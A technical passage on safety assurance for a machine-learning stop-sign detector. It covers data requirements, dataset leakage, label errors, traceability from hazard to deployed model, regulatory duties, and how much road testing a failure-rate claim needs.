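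They applied the patterns to SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, in the CARLA simulator. They included safe instructions partly because SimLingo would otherwise collect too many penalty points in the simulator. An assurance case for a real road would need a better reason, such as that a vehicle that ignored "stop, there's a child" could kill someone.

The patterns give a team a structure for its claims, but the team still has to attach rates to them. Wrongly obeying an instruction and wrongly refusing one are different errors, like misses and false detections, so each needs its own limit. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work. Until that work is done, a developer could restrict the vehicle to a short list of fixed commands and test each one in each driving situation, which is impossible for open-ended language.

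Lee and colleagues note that an outside supplier may update a large model without the system owner's control or knowledge, and that some of the model's abilities are discovered only after training. A claim about such a model should name the exact version and the instructions and tools used with it. If the supplier cannot keep that version fixed, the developer has no stable component to make a claim about.

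## Specifying the training data and tracing it to the deployed model

The claims for the stop-sign detector limit how often the vehicle may miss a sign. The developer cannot write those limits into a neural network, and can only choose data, train a model and measure the result. In aviation, engineers normally trace each software requirement through a design to lines of source code, and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this fails for a trained network because the training process and the weights take the place of the source code, and the requirements document specifies neither. The paper quotes an earlier aviation report that called the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

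The team needs a substitute for tracing requirements to code, so it writes down what the data must contain for each claim to hold. It then records which data went into which model. With these records, someone can follow the links from a hazard to the model file in the vehicle and back.

### The five data requirements

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues sort data requirements under four properties. Relevance is how well the data represent the vehicle's surroundings and equipment. Accuracy concerns errors and inconsistencies in collecting, processing and labelling the data. Balance is the number of samples in each class, and completeness is how well the samples cover the conditions in the robustness requirement.

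The example starts with about 52,000 images of traffic signs in 43 classes. The images come from German roads, but the vehicle is intended for the UK.

| Requirement | Property | What it demands | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Relevance | Images sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | Compared the two cameras and found similar performance and identical resolution |
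| DR2 | Relevance | Only signs found on UK roads | Searched for images of other signs and removed them |
| DR3 | Accuracy | Each box contains the entire sign, including any hidden part | Trained the labellers and checked a random sample of boxes |
| DR4 | Balance | An equal number of samples for each sign in the UK regulations | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
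| DR5 | Completeness | Samples for each viable combination of conditions | Added synthetic images because heavy rain was too rare |

Removing German signs meets DR2 as worded, but DR4 still fails for UK signs that Germany doesn't have. Stop signs look much the same in both countries, but their surroundings differ. Germans drive on the right, so most signs are on the opposite side of the image from where they would appear to a UK vehicle. Flipping the images would correct the side but would also reverse the word "STOP".

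DR1 has a different weakness, because two testers could disagree about what "sufficiently representative" means. Hawkins says in a note that the images should also match the camera's position on the vehicle, but the evidence he gives covers only performance and resolution. A testable version might require every image to come from a camera mounted between 1.2 and 1.5 metres above the road (illustrative values).

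DR3 is the most precise of the five, and it matters for position as well as detection. Suppose one labeller draws a box around the whole of a half-hidden sign and another draws it around only the visible half. A detector that learned to box only the visible part would report a box half as wide. If the vehicle estimates distance from apparent width, it would place a sign 40 metres away at 80 metres.

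The merged wildlife class doesn't meet DR4 as worded, because DR4 counts each sign separately. If the vehicle slows down in the same way for deer and cattle, merging is sensible, and the team should record that reason and reword the requirement. Equal numbers of samples per class are also a poor proxy for safety. Paterson and colleagues describe the underlying aim better, as having enough samples of each class to meet the safety requirements. A stop sign may need many more than a parking sign. Hawkins adds that verification data should not be balanced to equal numbers. One reason is that an error rate measured on an artificial mix of signs would not be the rate on the road.

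### Keeping test images separate

The team in the example sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If it picks them at random, the test may be much too easy. Suppose the camera took 30 frames of each physical sign. The chance that a given sign has no frame in the test set is 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800, so nearly every sign would have frames in both the training and test sets. A detector could then score well by memorizing particular signs and hedges.

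Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, call this problem dataset leakage. They cite research on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test sets include the same places. When the researchers separated the sets by location, mapping models' measured performance dropped significantly.

In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks for test data that share no data point with the training and validation data. Two consecutive frames of the same sign could be split between the training and test sets and still pass that check, because they are different images. The data requirements for the detector therefore need a sixth entry requiring all images of one physical sign, and preferably of one road, to go into the same set.

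### Covering the combinations

DR5 asks for samples of each viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, hidden area and damage. The ranges in the previous section give 1,728 combinations of these conditions, so covering every sign class takes:

1,728 × 43 sign classes = 74,304 combinations

With 52,000 images, at least 22,304 of the 74,304 combinations of sign class and conditions have no image. Stop signs alone have the same problem, because an average class has about 1,209 images for 1,728 combinations of conditions.

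The check in the example is also weaker than DR5. Paterson and colleagues map each image to its conditions in a table and report that there were too few images with heavy rain. Counting one condition at a time can't show whether combinations are present. A dataset might have 1,000 images in heavy rain, all taken by day, and 1,000 images taken after dark, all in dry weather. Both counts would seem sufficient, but the dataset would have no images of heavy rain after dark.

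#### Viable combinations

Counting only "viable" combinations reduces the number, but neither publication lists which ones qualify. For example, if the team excluded glare after dark (432 combinations) and glare in dense fog (another 216), 1,080 combinations would remain per class, or 46,440 across all 43 classes. The development set has about 41,600 images before any images are removed, so it would still be too small to hold one of each.

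Each exclusion also leaves something untested. For example, a team might exclude "glare after dark" because it considered only the sun and overlooked the headlights of oncoming lorries. It would then have no images of headlight glare and no reason to look for them. The team should record a reason for every exclusion and check that reason against the operating domain.

#### Pairwise coverage

Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of one condition appears at least once with every value of every other condition. The six conditions have 183 such pairs, and one image covers 15 of them, so a small set of images can cover them all. The set needs at least 16 combinations, because rain and fog alone have 16 pairs, and a well-chosen set of 25 is enough. If the sign class counts as a seventh condition, the minimum rises to 172.

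The smaller set misses some combinations of three or more conditions. Fog, ambient light and hidden area have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, so a set of 25 must leave out at least 11. One of those left out could be a half-hidden sign in fog and low light, the hard case that Hawkins's domain experts asked the test team to add.

Pairwise coverage also counts a pair as covered after one image. In conventional software, one test of a pair often exposes a fault, because the same code runs every time that pair occurs. With a neural network, one correct answer on a wet night is weak evidence that it will be correct on the next, so the team needs many images of each pair to estimate a failure rate.

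#### Hypercubes

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that, in aviation, EASA requires evidence that the operating domain contains no safety gaps. It suggests dividing the domain into hypercubes, boxes with one dimension per condition, and checking how densely the data fill them. This finds missing combinations that counting each condition separately would miss, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with five ranges each give 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million boxes.

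No team will collect images for every combination of conditions, so it has to choose which to cover. A reasonable requirement for the stop-sign detector would be images of every viable pair of conditions, plus a minimum number of real images for each larger combination that the hazard analysis or experienced drivers identify as dangerous. If the team can't get images of such a combination, it can narrow the operating domain or rely on another control. The list of conditions needs the same scrutiny, because a dataset could cover every combination of rain and fog and still have no images of snow on the sign.

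### How often labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller measured label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the test sets and was at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large image collection. These figures are minimums because the algorithm could not flag every error.

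A check of driving data gave a much worse result. In 2020 Roboflow, which sells tools for managing image data, examined 15,000 images from an open dataset published by the online school Udacity and found problems in 4,986 of them (33%), including hundreds of unlabelled pedestrians. Roboflow had a commercial interest in the finding, and a contractor working to a safety standard should produce data with fewer errors than a free dataset. Even so, the two results make it unsafe to assume that errors are negligible.

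Label errors do the most harm in the verification data. Suppose the labels omit the sign on one approach in 100, perhaps because a branch mostly hides it. A detector that misses exactly those signs gets a perfect score, even though it misses 100 times as many signs as the claim allows. A better detector that finds them gets a lower score because they are counted as false detections.

Random sampling, the check used for DR3, can't rule out errors at this level, as the earlier example of altered labels showed. Having two people label every image helps only if they overlook different signs, and both are likely to overlook the one behind the branch. For verification data, the test team can avoid the problem by using a road survey to list the stop signs on the route, so the correct answer doesn't depend on what anyone saw in the image.

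Many companies now use a model to draw the bounding boxes that label training data. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm report that such models make unpredictable errors, which slow human review. Automated checks can help, but a checking model trained on the same labels may repeat their errors. If the labelling model also produces the test labels, a detector that reproduces that model's errors is scored as correct.

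### The trace, link by link

Kroll and colleagues define traceability as the ability to track a system's design and behaviour back to requirements or decisions. The trace for the stop-sign detector has nine items. The entries in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Item | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hazard log | Vehicle enters a junction without stopping; see claim 12 |
| Claim | Safety case | Claim 12; depends on DR1 to DR5 |
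| Data requirement | Data specification and a report justifying it | DR5; at least 50 real images of stop signs in heavy rain after dark |
| Dataset version | Manifest, its hash and a datasheet | Version 7 |
| Sample | One line of the manifest | Image 20417; stop sign, heavy rain, dark, half hidden; development set |
| Source and label record | Data generation log and labelling log | Camera, road and date; contractor's batch L-17; labelling instructions, version 3 |
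| Training run | Model development log | Run 88; dataset version 7, starting weights, code, settings and random seed |
| Weights | Hash and AI bill of materials | Output of run 88 |
| Deployed file | Hash, conversion log and signed release record | Compressed for the vehicle's chip; in 4,000 vehicles |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the code. The manifest lists every sample in the dataset with its hash, and the team can compute one hash for the whole version:

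V = H(H(s₁) ‖ H(s₂) ‖ … ‖ H(sₙ))

Here H is the hash function, s is one image with its label record, and ‖ joins the codes end to end. If someone corrects a single box, V changes, which distinguishes the corrected dataset from the old one but doesn't show whether the correction was right.

The two logs come from AMLAS. The data generation log records how the team collected, processed and augmented the data, and why. The model development log records decisions about the model and the reasons for them. A datasheet summarizes a dataset for people who did not make it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposes a standard list of questions for a datasheet to answer, including why the dataset was created, what it contains and which uses to avoid.

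An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a product. Two formats for software bills of materials now cover AI. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has included profiles for AI and datasets since version 3.0, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, has described machine-learning models since version 1.5. Both are useful for passing information between a supplier and a buyer, but they normally list a dataset as one item, so the team still needs the manifest to find an individual image.

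The last links in the trace need particular care because the model file changes between training and installation in the vehicle. EASA's concept paper describes how developers freeze a trained model, remove the parts needed only for training, convert it to another format and may also compress it. Each step changes the file's hash, so comparing hashes can't show that the deployed file came from run 88. EASA asks developers to identify every conversion, record the tools used and validate the effect on the model's behaviour, and to set tolerances for comparing the outputs of the trained and converted models.

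Repeating the training may not reproduce the same weights, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and the small rounding differences grow during training. The proof that a run used a particular dataset version is therefore a log written at the time, which the training software should write automatically.

### From a bad label batch to the claims

Suppose an auditor discovers that the contractor's staff did not label signs seen at a sharp angle in batch L-17, which contains 1,200 images. The labelling log identifies the images, and the manifest shows that 960 of them are in the development set and 240 in the internal test set of dataset version 7. The model development log shows that run 88 used this version, and the release record lists the vehicles that carry the resulting model.

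The trace in the other direction leads to the affected claims. The claim that the dataset meets DR3 is now false. The claim that the team chose the best candidate model is no longer supported, because the 240 wrong test labels favoured detectors that ignore angled signs. The team can fix this second problem quickly by relabelling the images and scoring the stored candidates again.

Claim 12, about detecting signs 40 metres before the line, may still hold, depending on who produced the verification data. If other people collected and labelled those data, the result is still a valid measurement of the deployed detector. If the same contractor labelled them under the same instructions, the result may not count the signs that the detector misses, and the claim has no reliable evidence until someone corrects the labels. Without the label record, the team would have to assume that the same contractor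 and instructions were used.

The team should also check which conditions the batch contained. L-17 is 2.3% of the 52,000 images, but it might hold 45 of the 50 images of stop signs in heavy rain after dark. The robustness claim for that combination would then need a new review even if the overall numbers barely change.

### From a missed sign to the data

Suppose a vehicle passes a stop sign without detecting it, at night in heavy rain, with a branch across half the sign. The team starts from the deployed file's hash, which identifies the conversion and the weights from run 88. It replays the recorded frames through the laboratory model and the compressed, deployed model. If only the laboratory model detects the sign, the conversion is a more likely cause than the training data.

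If both miss it, the team follows the link to dataset version 7 and searches the manifest for stop signs in the same conditions. It might find six images, five with synthetic rain and one from batch L-17, which would be a strong reason to suspect the data and reopen DR5. The team also checks whether the junction was inside the operating domain. If it was outside, the vehicle's ability to recognise the domain's limits needs attention too.

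The search finds data that bear on the miss, which is different from finding its cause. To measure the effect of sample i, the team would have to train again without it and compare the loss on the missed sign, x*:

Δᵢ = ℓ(h₋ᵢ(x*), y*) − ℓ(h(x*), y*)

Here h₋ᵢ is the model trained without the sample. If each run took ten hours, retraining once for each of the 52,000 images would take about 59 years on one machine. Most of the measured differences would also be meaningless, because the random starting point and the order of the images can change the result more than removing one sample does.

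Koh and Liang proposed a shortcut in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which estimates the effect without retraining:

Δᵢ ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(x*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

The two gradients ∇ℓ show how each image's loss changes with the weights, and H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Roughly, a training image matters if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that changes the loss on the missed sign. The derivation assumes that training has reached a single, well-defined minimum, which large networks generally don't have. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and that their accuracy varied widely between test images. An engineer can use such a method to decide which labels to inspect first, but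 it is too unreliable to show in a safety case that a particular image caused a failure.

Testing a whole batch is more practical. The team can correct the labels in L-17, train several models with different random seeds, and compare them with models trained on the old labels. EASA already asks developers to analyse how replaced data points, labelling errors and random initialisation affect the learned model, which provides a baseline. If models trained on identical data miss between 0.8% and 1.2% of half-hidden signs, a 0.9% miss rate from one model trained on the corrected labels isn't evidence that the correction had an effect.

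Methods of this kind cannot identify an image that nobody collected. When the cause is a gap in the data, comparing the data specification with the manifest is more useful because it shows what is missing.

### Where the trace breaks

#### Reused weights

Hawkins's team starts from a network that an autonomous truck had used, because training from nothing is expensive. Gradient training changes the weights in steps, so the final weights are:

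w = w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

The 52,000 images determine the steps g, and η sets their size. The starting weights w₀ come from the truck's data, which none of the five requirements covers. The team could therefore remove every German sign from its own images and still deploy a network first trained on thousands of German signs.

Hawkins argues that the two driving scenarios are similar enough for faster learning "without compromising the ML safety requirements". Similarity is a good reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't show what the truck data contained. A truck's camera is usually higher than a car's, and the people who labelled the truck data may have boxed only the visible part of a sign. The truck may also have driven the roads in the verification data. If it did, the test isn't independent, and the manifest for the 52,000 images can't show the overlap.

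The best remedy is to obtain the truck project's dataset records and compare locations, labelling rules and sign classes. If the records no longer exist, the team should list w₀ in the bill of materials as a bought-in component, with its hash, supplier and known gaps, and collect verification images on roads or dates that the truck can't have covered. Training a second detector from random weights may also help, because differences between the two detectors show where w₀ affects detection. The comparison could still miss a rare behaviour inherited from the truck project. An attacker could have planted such a behaviour, and the security evidence should address that possibility.

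The break in traceability can go back several generations of models, because the truck's developers may themselves have started from a network trained on general photographs from the internet. With a large pre-trained driving model, almost all the training data may be untraceable.

#### Scraped images

The source record for an image from the internet may be only a web address. The page can change or disappear, so the team should store the image and its hash on the day of collection. The camera, place and date are often missing, so the team cannot show that the image meets DR1 or comes from a road outside the test set. Copies of the same image also circulate in different sizes with different hashes. Abbaspour and colleagues describe perceptual hashing, which gives similar codes to similar-looking images and can find such copies in the training and test data.

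#### Synthetic images

A synthetic image made by altering a photograph, for example by adding fog, needs at least two source records, one for the photograph and one for the program that altered it. If the photograph is in the training set, the altered copy must not go into the test set.

Hawkins uses simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. A common fog formula mixes each pixel of the clear image J with the colour of the fog A:

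I = tJ + (1 − t)A, where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. Visibility is about 3/β, so when visibility is 244 metres, the domain's limit, a sign keeps 61% of its contrast at 40 metres and 37% at 80 metres. Anyone with the photograph, the distances and β can reproduce the image. A program that applies the same haze to the whole picture makes distant signs too clear.

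The link is weaker for generative AI, because the team probably can't inspect the generator's own training data. The generator may produce rain that no camera would record, or alter the sign while the label stays the same. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, says that synthetic data, like real data, need checks for quality, bias and representativeness. Hawkins's team inspects a random sample of the generated images. A stronger check would compare the detector's miss rates on real and synthetic heavy rain. If the rates differ widely, the synthetic images can't fill the gap in DR5.

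#### Outside labellers

A labelling company may subcontract work, change its instructions halfway through or return only the final bounding boxes. The vehicle developer then can't tell which labels came from the same person or instructions. The contract should require a batch number, a code for each labeller, the version of the instructions, the result of any second check and a note of any box whose first version was drawn by a model. The developer can then find every image that one labeller or one instruction affected without knowing the labellers' names.

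### Data duties in standards and law

As Hawkins summarises it, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a defined lifecycle for datasets, from gathering to maintenance. The team must analyse how shortcomings in a dataset could violate a safety requirement and specify measures to prevent or reduce them. The standard also requires traceability between dataset requirements and the AI system's safety requirements. This covers only the upper part of the trace, so a team could comply by linking DR3 to claim 12 without knowing which images are in batch L-17.

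EASA's concept paper says developers should establish "an unambiguous traceability from the data sets to the source data", including intermediate versions, and show that they can reproduce each operation on the data. This is especially important for data cleaning, because nobody can judge the removal of images, such as those of German signs, from the images that remain. The paper also warns that correcting the data after a failed test can invalidate the test set, so the team may need a new one.

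The concept paper is only guidance, and the detailed specifications in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 are a proposal. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In its September 2026 summary, EASA lists controls on data collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness as part of AI assurance. It suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets.

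Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. They must also manage the data's origin, preparation and labelling, the assumptions behind the data and any gaps, and take account of where people will use the system. This last duty addresses mismatches such as using German images for a UK road, although the Act does not apply in Great Britain. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover the provenance of the data and the labelling procedures.

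These words are close to the four properties in AMLAS, but "representative" and "balanced" can conflict. For example, a dataset with equal numbers of every road sign does not represent any real road. A provider that balances its training data should record why this makes the system safer, and test the system on data with a realistic mix of signs.

Article 10, like most of the EU AI Act's duties, will apply to the maker of a stop-sign detector for the EU market only through later vehicle rules. For now, ISO/PAS 8800 is the more useful guide for that team, supplemented by EASA's stricter aviation rule on source data.

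### Whether a trace makes the vehicle safer

These records show where the data came from, but on their own they don't show whether the detector works. A team could trace every one of 52,000 images to its camera, labeller and licence, but if all of them were taken in dry, sunny weather, the detector would still fail in fog. A detector with poorly traced data could also perform very well.

Kroll and colleagues describe documentation as necessary for a working safety process but no guarantee of one, and they say that whether it reduces risk is an empirical question that still needs study. They warn that records can become, in a phrase they borrow, "expensive but meaningless rituals", and that many irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none because they hide the risk.

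The trace supports some claims about origin that a test result can't support alone. A low miss rate is evidence about the vehicle only if the test images were new to the model and the tested model is the one in the vehicle. After a fault, the trace also determines how much of the assurance case the team has to reopen. In the example of batch L-17, the label record let the team relabel 240 images instead of discarding the evidence for claim 12.

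This suggests that a record is worth keeping only if someone can name the question it would help answer and the decision that depends on the answer. To test the trace, the team can pick a vehicle and a labelling batch at random every few months and ask an engineer who did not build the records to run both searches. If the engineer can't finish in a day, the records need repair before an accident makes the search urgent. Outsiders can try the same exercise on the traceability matrix for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system with a published safety case.

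In the safety case for the stop-sign detector, the trace belongs under the claims about independence, versions and data quality. The claim that the detector misses at most one sign in 10,000 approaches needs test results, and the trace can only show that those results came from testing the right detector.

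## How much testing a claim needs

The main claim for the stop-sign detector allows one miss in 10,000 approaches. A test team could drive past 1,000 stop signs without a miss and still know little about this claim, because a detector that misses ten times as often as the claim allows has a 37% chance of producing the same result. The number of approaches needed depends on the limit in the claim, the confidence the team wants, and whether the approaches are independent.

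### The zero-miss sample size

Suppose the detector misses each sign with probability p, and the result of one approach doesn't affect another. The chance of n approaches without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a detector at the limit to have only a 5% chance of passing, so it sets (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 5%, the team needs 59 approaches without a miss. For a limit of one in 10,000, it needs 29,956 approaches, or about 150,000 miles if the vehicle meets 200 signs per 1,000 miles. When the limit is small, the number of approaches needed is close to 3 divided by the limit, so a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as much testing.

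Engineers call this 95% confidence because a detector exactly at the limit would pass only one such test in 20. The figure is not the probability that the detector meets the claim.

A good detector can also fail. One that misses a sign in 100,000, ten times better than the claim requires, has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 29,956 approaches. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the zero-failure formula for whole vehicles and also gave a version that allows some failures. For the stop-sign claim it gives:

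| Misses allowed | Approaches needed | Miles | Chance that the better detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 237,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 315,000 | 97% |

The team has to choose a row before the test. If it plans for no misses, sees one and then extends the test to 47,400 approaches, it gives a bad detector a second chance to pass.

Measuring the miss rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating it to within 20% takes about 96 misses by Kalra and Paddock's method. At one miss per 10,000 approaches, that means 960,000 approaches, or 4.8 million miles.

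### Approaches that are not independent

Each approach counts as one trial, however many frames it contains. With 29 frames per approach, as in the earlier example, 30,000 frames come from only about 1,030 approaches. If the detector misses none of those signs, the result supports a claim of at most about one miss in 345 approaches.

Whole approaches can repeat each other too. Suppose the test vehicle drives past the same 500 signs 60 times each, for a total of 30,000 approaches. If a miss depends entirely on the sign, perhaps because of a branch or a confusing background, the team has tested 500 cases and can support a limit of one in 167. Survey statisticians use a formula for situations between these extremes:

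effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of passes per sign and ρ is the correlation between results at the same sign. If ρ is only 0.1, the 30,000 approaches provide about as much evidence as 4,350 independent ones. A test without misses contains no information about ρ, so the team has to estimate it from something more common, such as missed frames. It's usually better to drive past more signs than to drive past the same signs more often.

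### Differences between the test and service

The formula also assumes that the test approaches are a fair sample of those in service. The same detector misses more signs where difficult conditions, such as half-hidden signs, are more common, so it can meet the claim in one region and fail it in another.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) saw the same problem in conventional software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, they wrote that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and that nobody could predict it for one environment from tests in another.

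A team that measures each condition separately can do somewhat better. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* divides the inputs into small cells and adds up their failure rates:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Here λᵢ is the failure rate in cell i and Opᵢ is the probability that the next input in service falls in that cell. If the vehicle goes on sale in a wetter region, the team can change the Opᵢ values and recalculate λ without repeating the test. But this works only for conditions the team has listed and tested, and the new values need their own evidence. None of this applies to the attack claim, which sets no failure rate.

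### Fixing failures and testing again

If the detector misses two signs in the test and the developers retrain it, the count for the new version starts at zero. The team can't drop the two misses and keep the other 29,954 results, because retraining may have changed the detector's output on any of them.

Engineers have models that predict how reliability grows as developers fix faults. In one example from Littlewood and Strigini, a command and control system's estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold, from 289 to 1,054, between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

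Reliability growth models usually assume that every fix works, or they average out the ones that don't. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied growth models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's automated vehicles while the company was updating the software. The trend from a growth model can help plan a test programme. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that a growth model alone can't support a claim about the failure rate, and that each software version needs some road testing.

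Repeated testing also gives bad detectors more chances to pass. If the team tests ten versions that are all exactly at the limit, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reusing the same data is worse, because if the developers see the two missed signs and add similar images to the training set, the next version will probably find those two signs but may still miss others like them elsewhere. Someone outside the development team should therefore hold the verification data, log every use and replace the data once the developers have seen individual results.

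### Testing each condition separately

A good overall result can hide a dangerous condition, so a team might want to test all 1,728 combinations of conditions separately. At 59 trials each, this takes 101,952 trials and supports only the claim that the miss rate in each combination is at most 5%. For the robustness claim, which allows one miss in 1,000, the team needs 2,995 trials per combination, or about 5.2 million in total.

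With so many separate tests, some results will be wrong by chance. A detector that misses 5% of signs in every combination would pass about 86 of the 59-trial tests. A detector that misses 1% in every combination, a fifth of the limit, would fail about 770. To have less than a 5% chance of passing any bad combination, the team would need 204 trials of each combination, or 352,512 in total.

The team can run tests of this kind for only a short list of dangerous combinations. Testing ten combinations at 2,995 trials each takes about as many approaches as testing the main claim. For the rest, the team has to argue from results in neighbouring conditions, and a reviewer should be able to see which combinations depend on that argument.

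### Claims too strict for any test

Littlewood and Strigini argued that some reliability requirements are so strict that nobody can show by testing that a system meets them. Their best-known example is civil aircraft, where critical systems must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. That requirement is reasonable, since it allows about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But with no prior knowledge about a program, the chance that it runs for a further time t after a failure-free test of length t₀ is:

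R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another failure-free period as long as the test is therefore 50%. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, a team would have to test for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The same formula applies to the stop-sign detector if t counts approaches. After 30,000 approaches without a miss, there is an even chance of a miss in the next 30,000. This is consistent with the 95% confidence result, because a detector at the limit of that result would miss about three signs in 30,000 approaches. If 4,000 vehicles each drove 30 miles a day, they would make 30,000 approaches in 30 hours.

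Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion for road deaths. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles travelling at 25 mph, day and night, would take 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough for those, provided the vehicles had none.

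The stop-sign claim is much easier to test. The same fleet would cover 150,000 miles in two and a half days, though finding enough different signs and bad weather would take longer. The limits of test driving become important when the safety case moves from missed signs to deaths. If the vehicle misses a sign every 50,000 miles and one miss in 1,000 leads to a collision, it has one such collision every 50 million miles. Test driving can support the rate of missed signs, but the fraction that lead to collisions has to come from traffic data, simulation and tests of the emergency brake, so the final result depends on the quality of that evidence.

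### Starting from prior evidence

One response to these limits is to combine test results with what the team already knows about how it built the detector and how earlier ones performed. Bayesian statistics provides a way to do this. Before the test, the team states its beliefs about the miss rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then updates that distribution with the results.

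Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian methods but do not think these methods solve the problem. If a team needs a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 hours, it must essentially believe in the million hours before testing starts. A developer's record rarely justifies such a belief. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the team knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successful detectors, that chance is 90%, assuming the ninth is similar to the others.

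Zhao and colleagues accept that road testing alone cannot feasibly demonstrate very low accident rates, but think prior knowledge can help substantially if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety. They use conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that an assessor can seldom justify a complete prior but may be able to justify one or two statements about it. The method uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit these statements.

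In a simple version, the team is θ sure before testing that the miss rate is at most ε, and claims nothing else. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit p. After n approaches without a miss, the team's confidence in the claim is:

C = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

With p at one in 10,000 and ε at one in 100,000, the number of approaches needed for C = 95% is:

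| Belief before the test (θ) | Approaches without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

A team that starts 90% sure needs almost three quarters less driving, and one that starts 95% sure needs no test. The dispute is therefore mostly about how anyone could justify this starting confidence, θ. A reviewer should ask for evidence for θ as carefully as for test results, and should check that the team didn't also use the test results to justify θ.

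Even a prior meant to express ignorance can shorten the test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that the Jeffreys prior, a common choice, puts more weight on failure rates near zero than a flat prior does. For the stop-sign claim, a flat prior requires about 30,000 approaches and the Jeffreys prior about 19,200. Switching priors would therefore reduce the required driving by about a third without adding any evidence about the detector.

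#### Evidence from small changes to known inputs

The *Reliability Assessment* paper suggests a source of prior knowledge for learned components. Assessors estimate how often each cell of similar inputs occurs in service, then test the model on random inputs around known examples. This turns one labelled image into many tests, assuming that a small enough change can't alter the correct answer.

The method depends on seven assumptions, including that the data represent conditions in service and that estimates for different cells are independent. The most worrying assumption is that the model does better than random guessing in every cell, which the assessors use to justify taking its majority answer as correct where they have no labelled data. If a detector always mistakes a certain faded sign for an advertising board, the method would count the mistake as a success. The paper acknowledges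 that this is a strong assumption for a model that performs very poorly in some regions.

In the paper's two-dimensional example, the model got 1.8% of the test points wrong, but the method estimated a failure rate of 0.489% with an upper bound of 0.490%. The paper attributes the difference to the model's robustness. But if the test points are representative of service, the error rate on them also estimates the failure rate, so the bound looks too low. It accounts for statistical uncertainty but not for the chance that an assumption is false.

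The paper also reports a trial of the method on a small ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Training against manipulated images had lowered the estimated failure rate in other experiments, but here it reduced the detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. According to the paper, such a trade-off can make a detector less reliable overall. The method covers only classification, so position, timing and tracking still need their own evidence.

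#### Evidence by situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate Bayesian estimate for each combination of conditions, then weights the estimates by how often each combination occurs. If the system assigns an 80% probability to rain and the detector misses an object, the method adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

They tested it on a detector trained with BDD100K, a public set of driving images. The results for people were:

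| Conditions | Found | Missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
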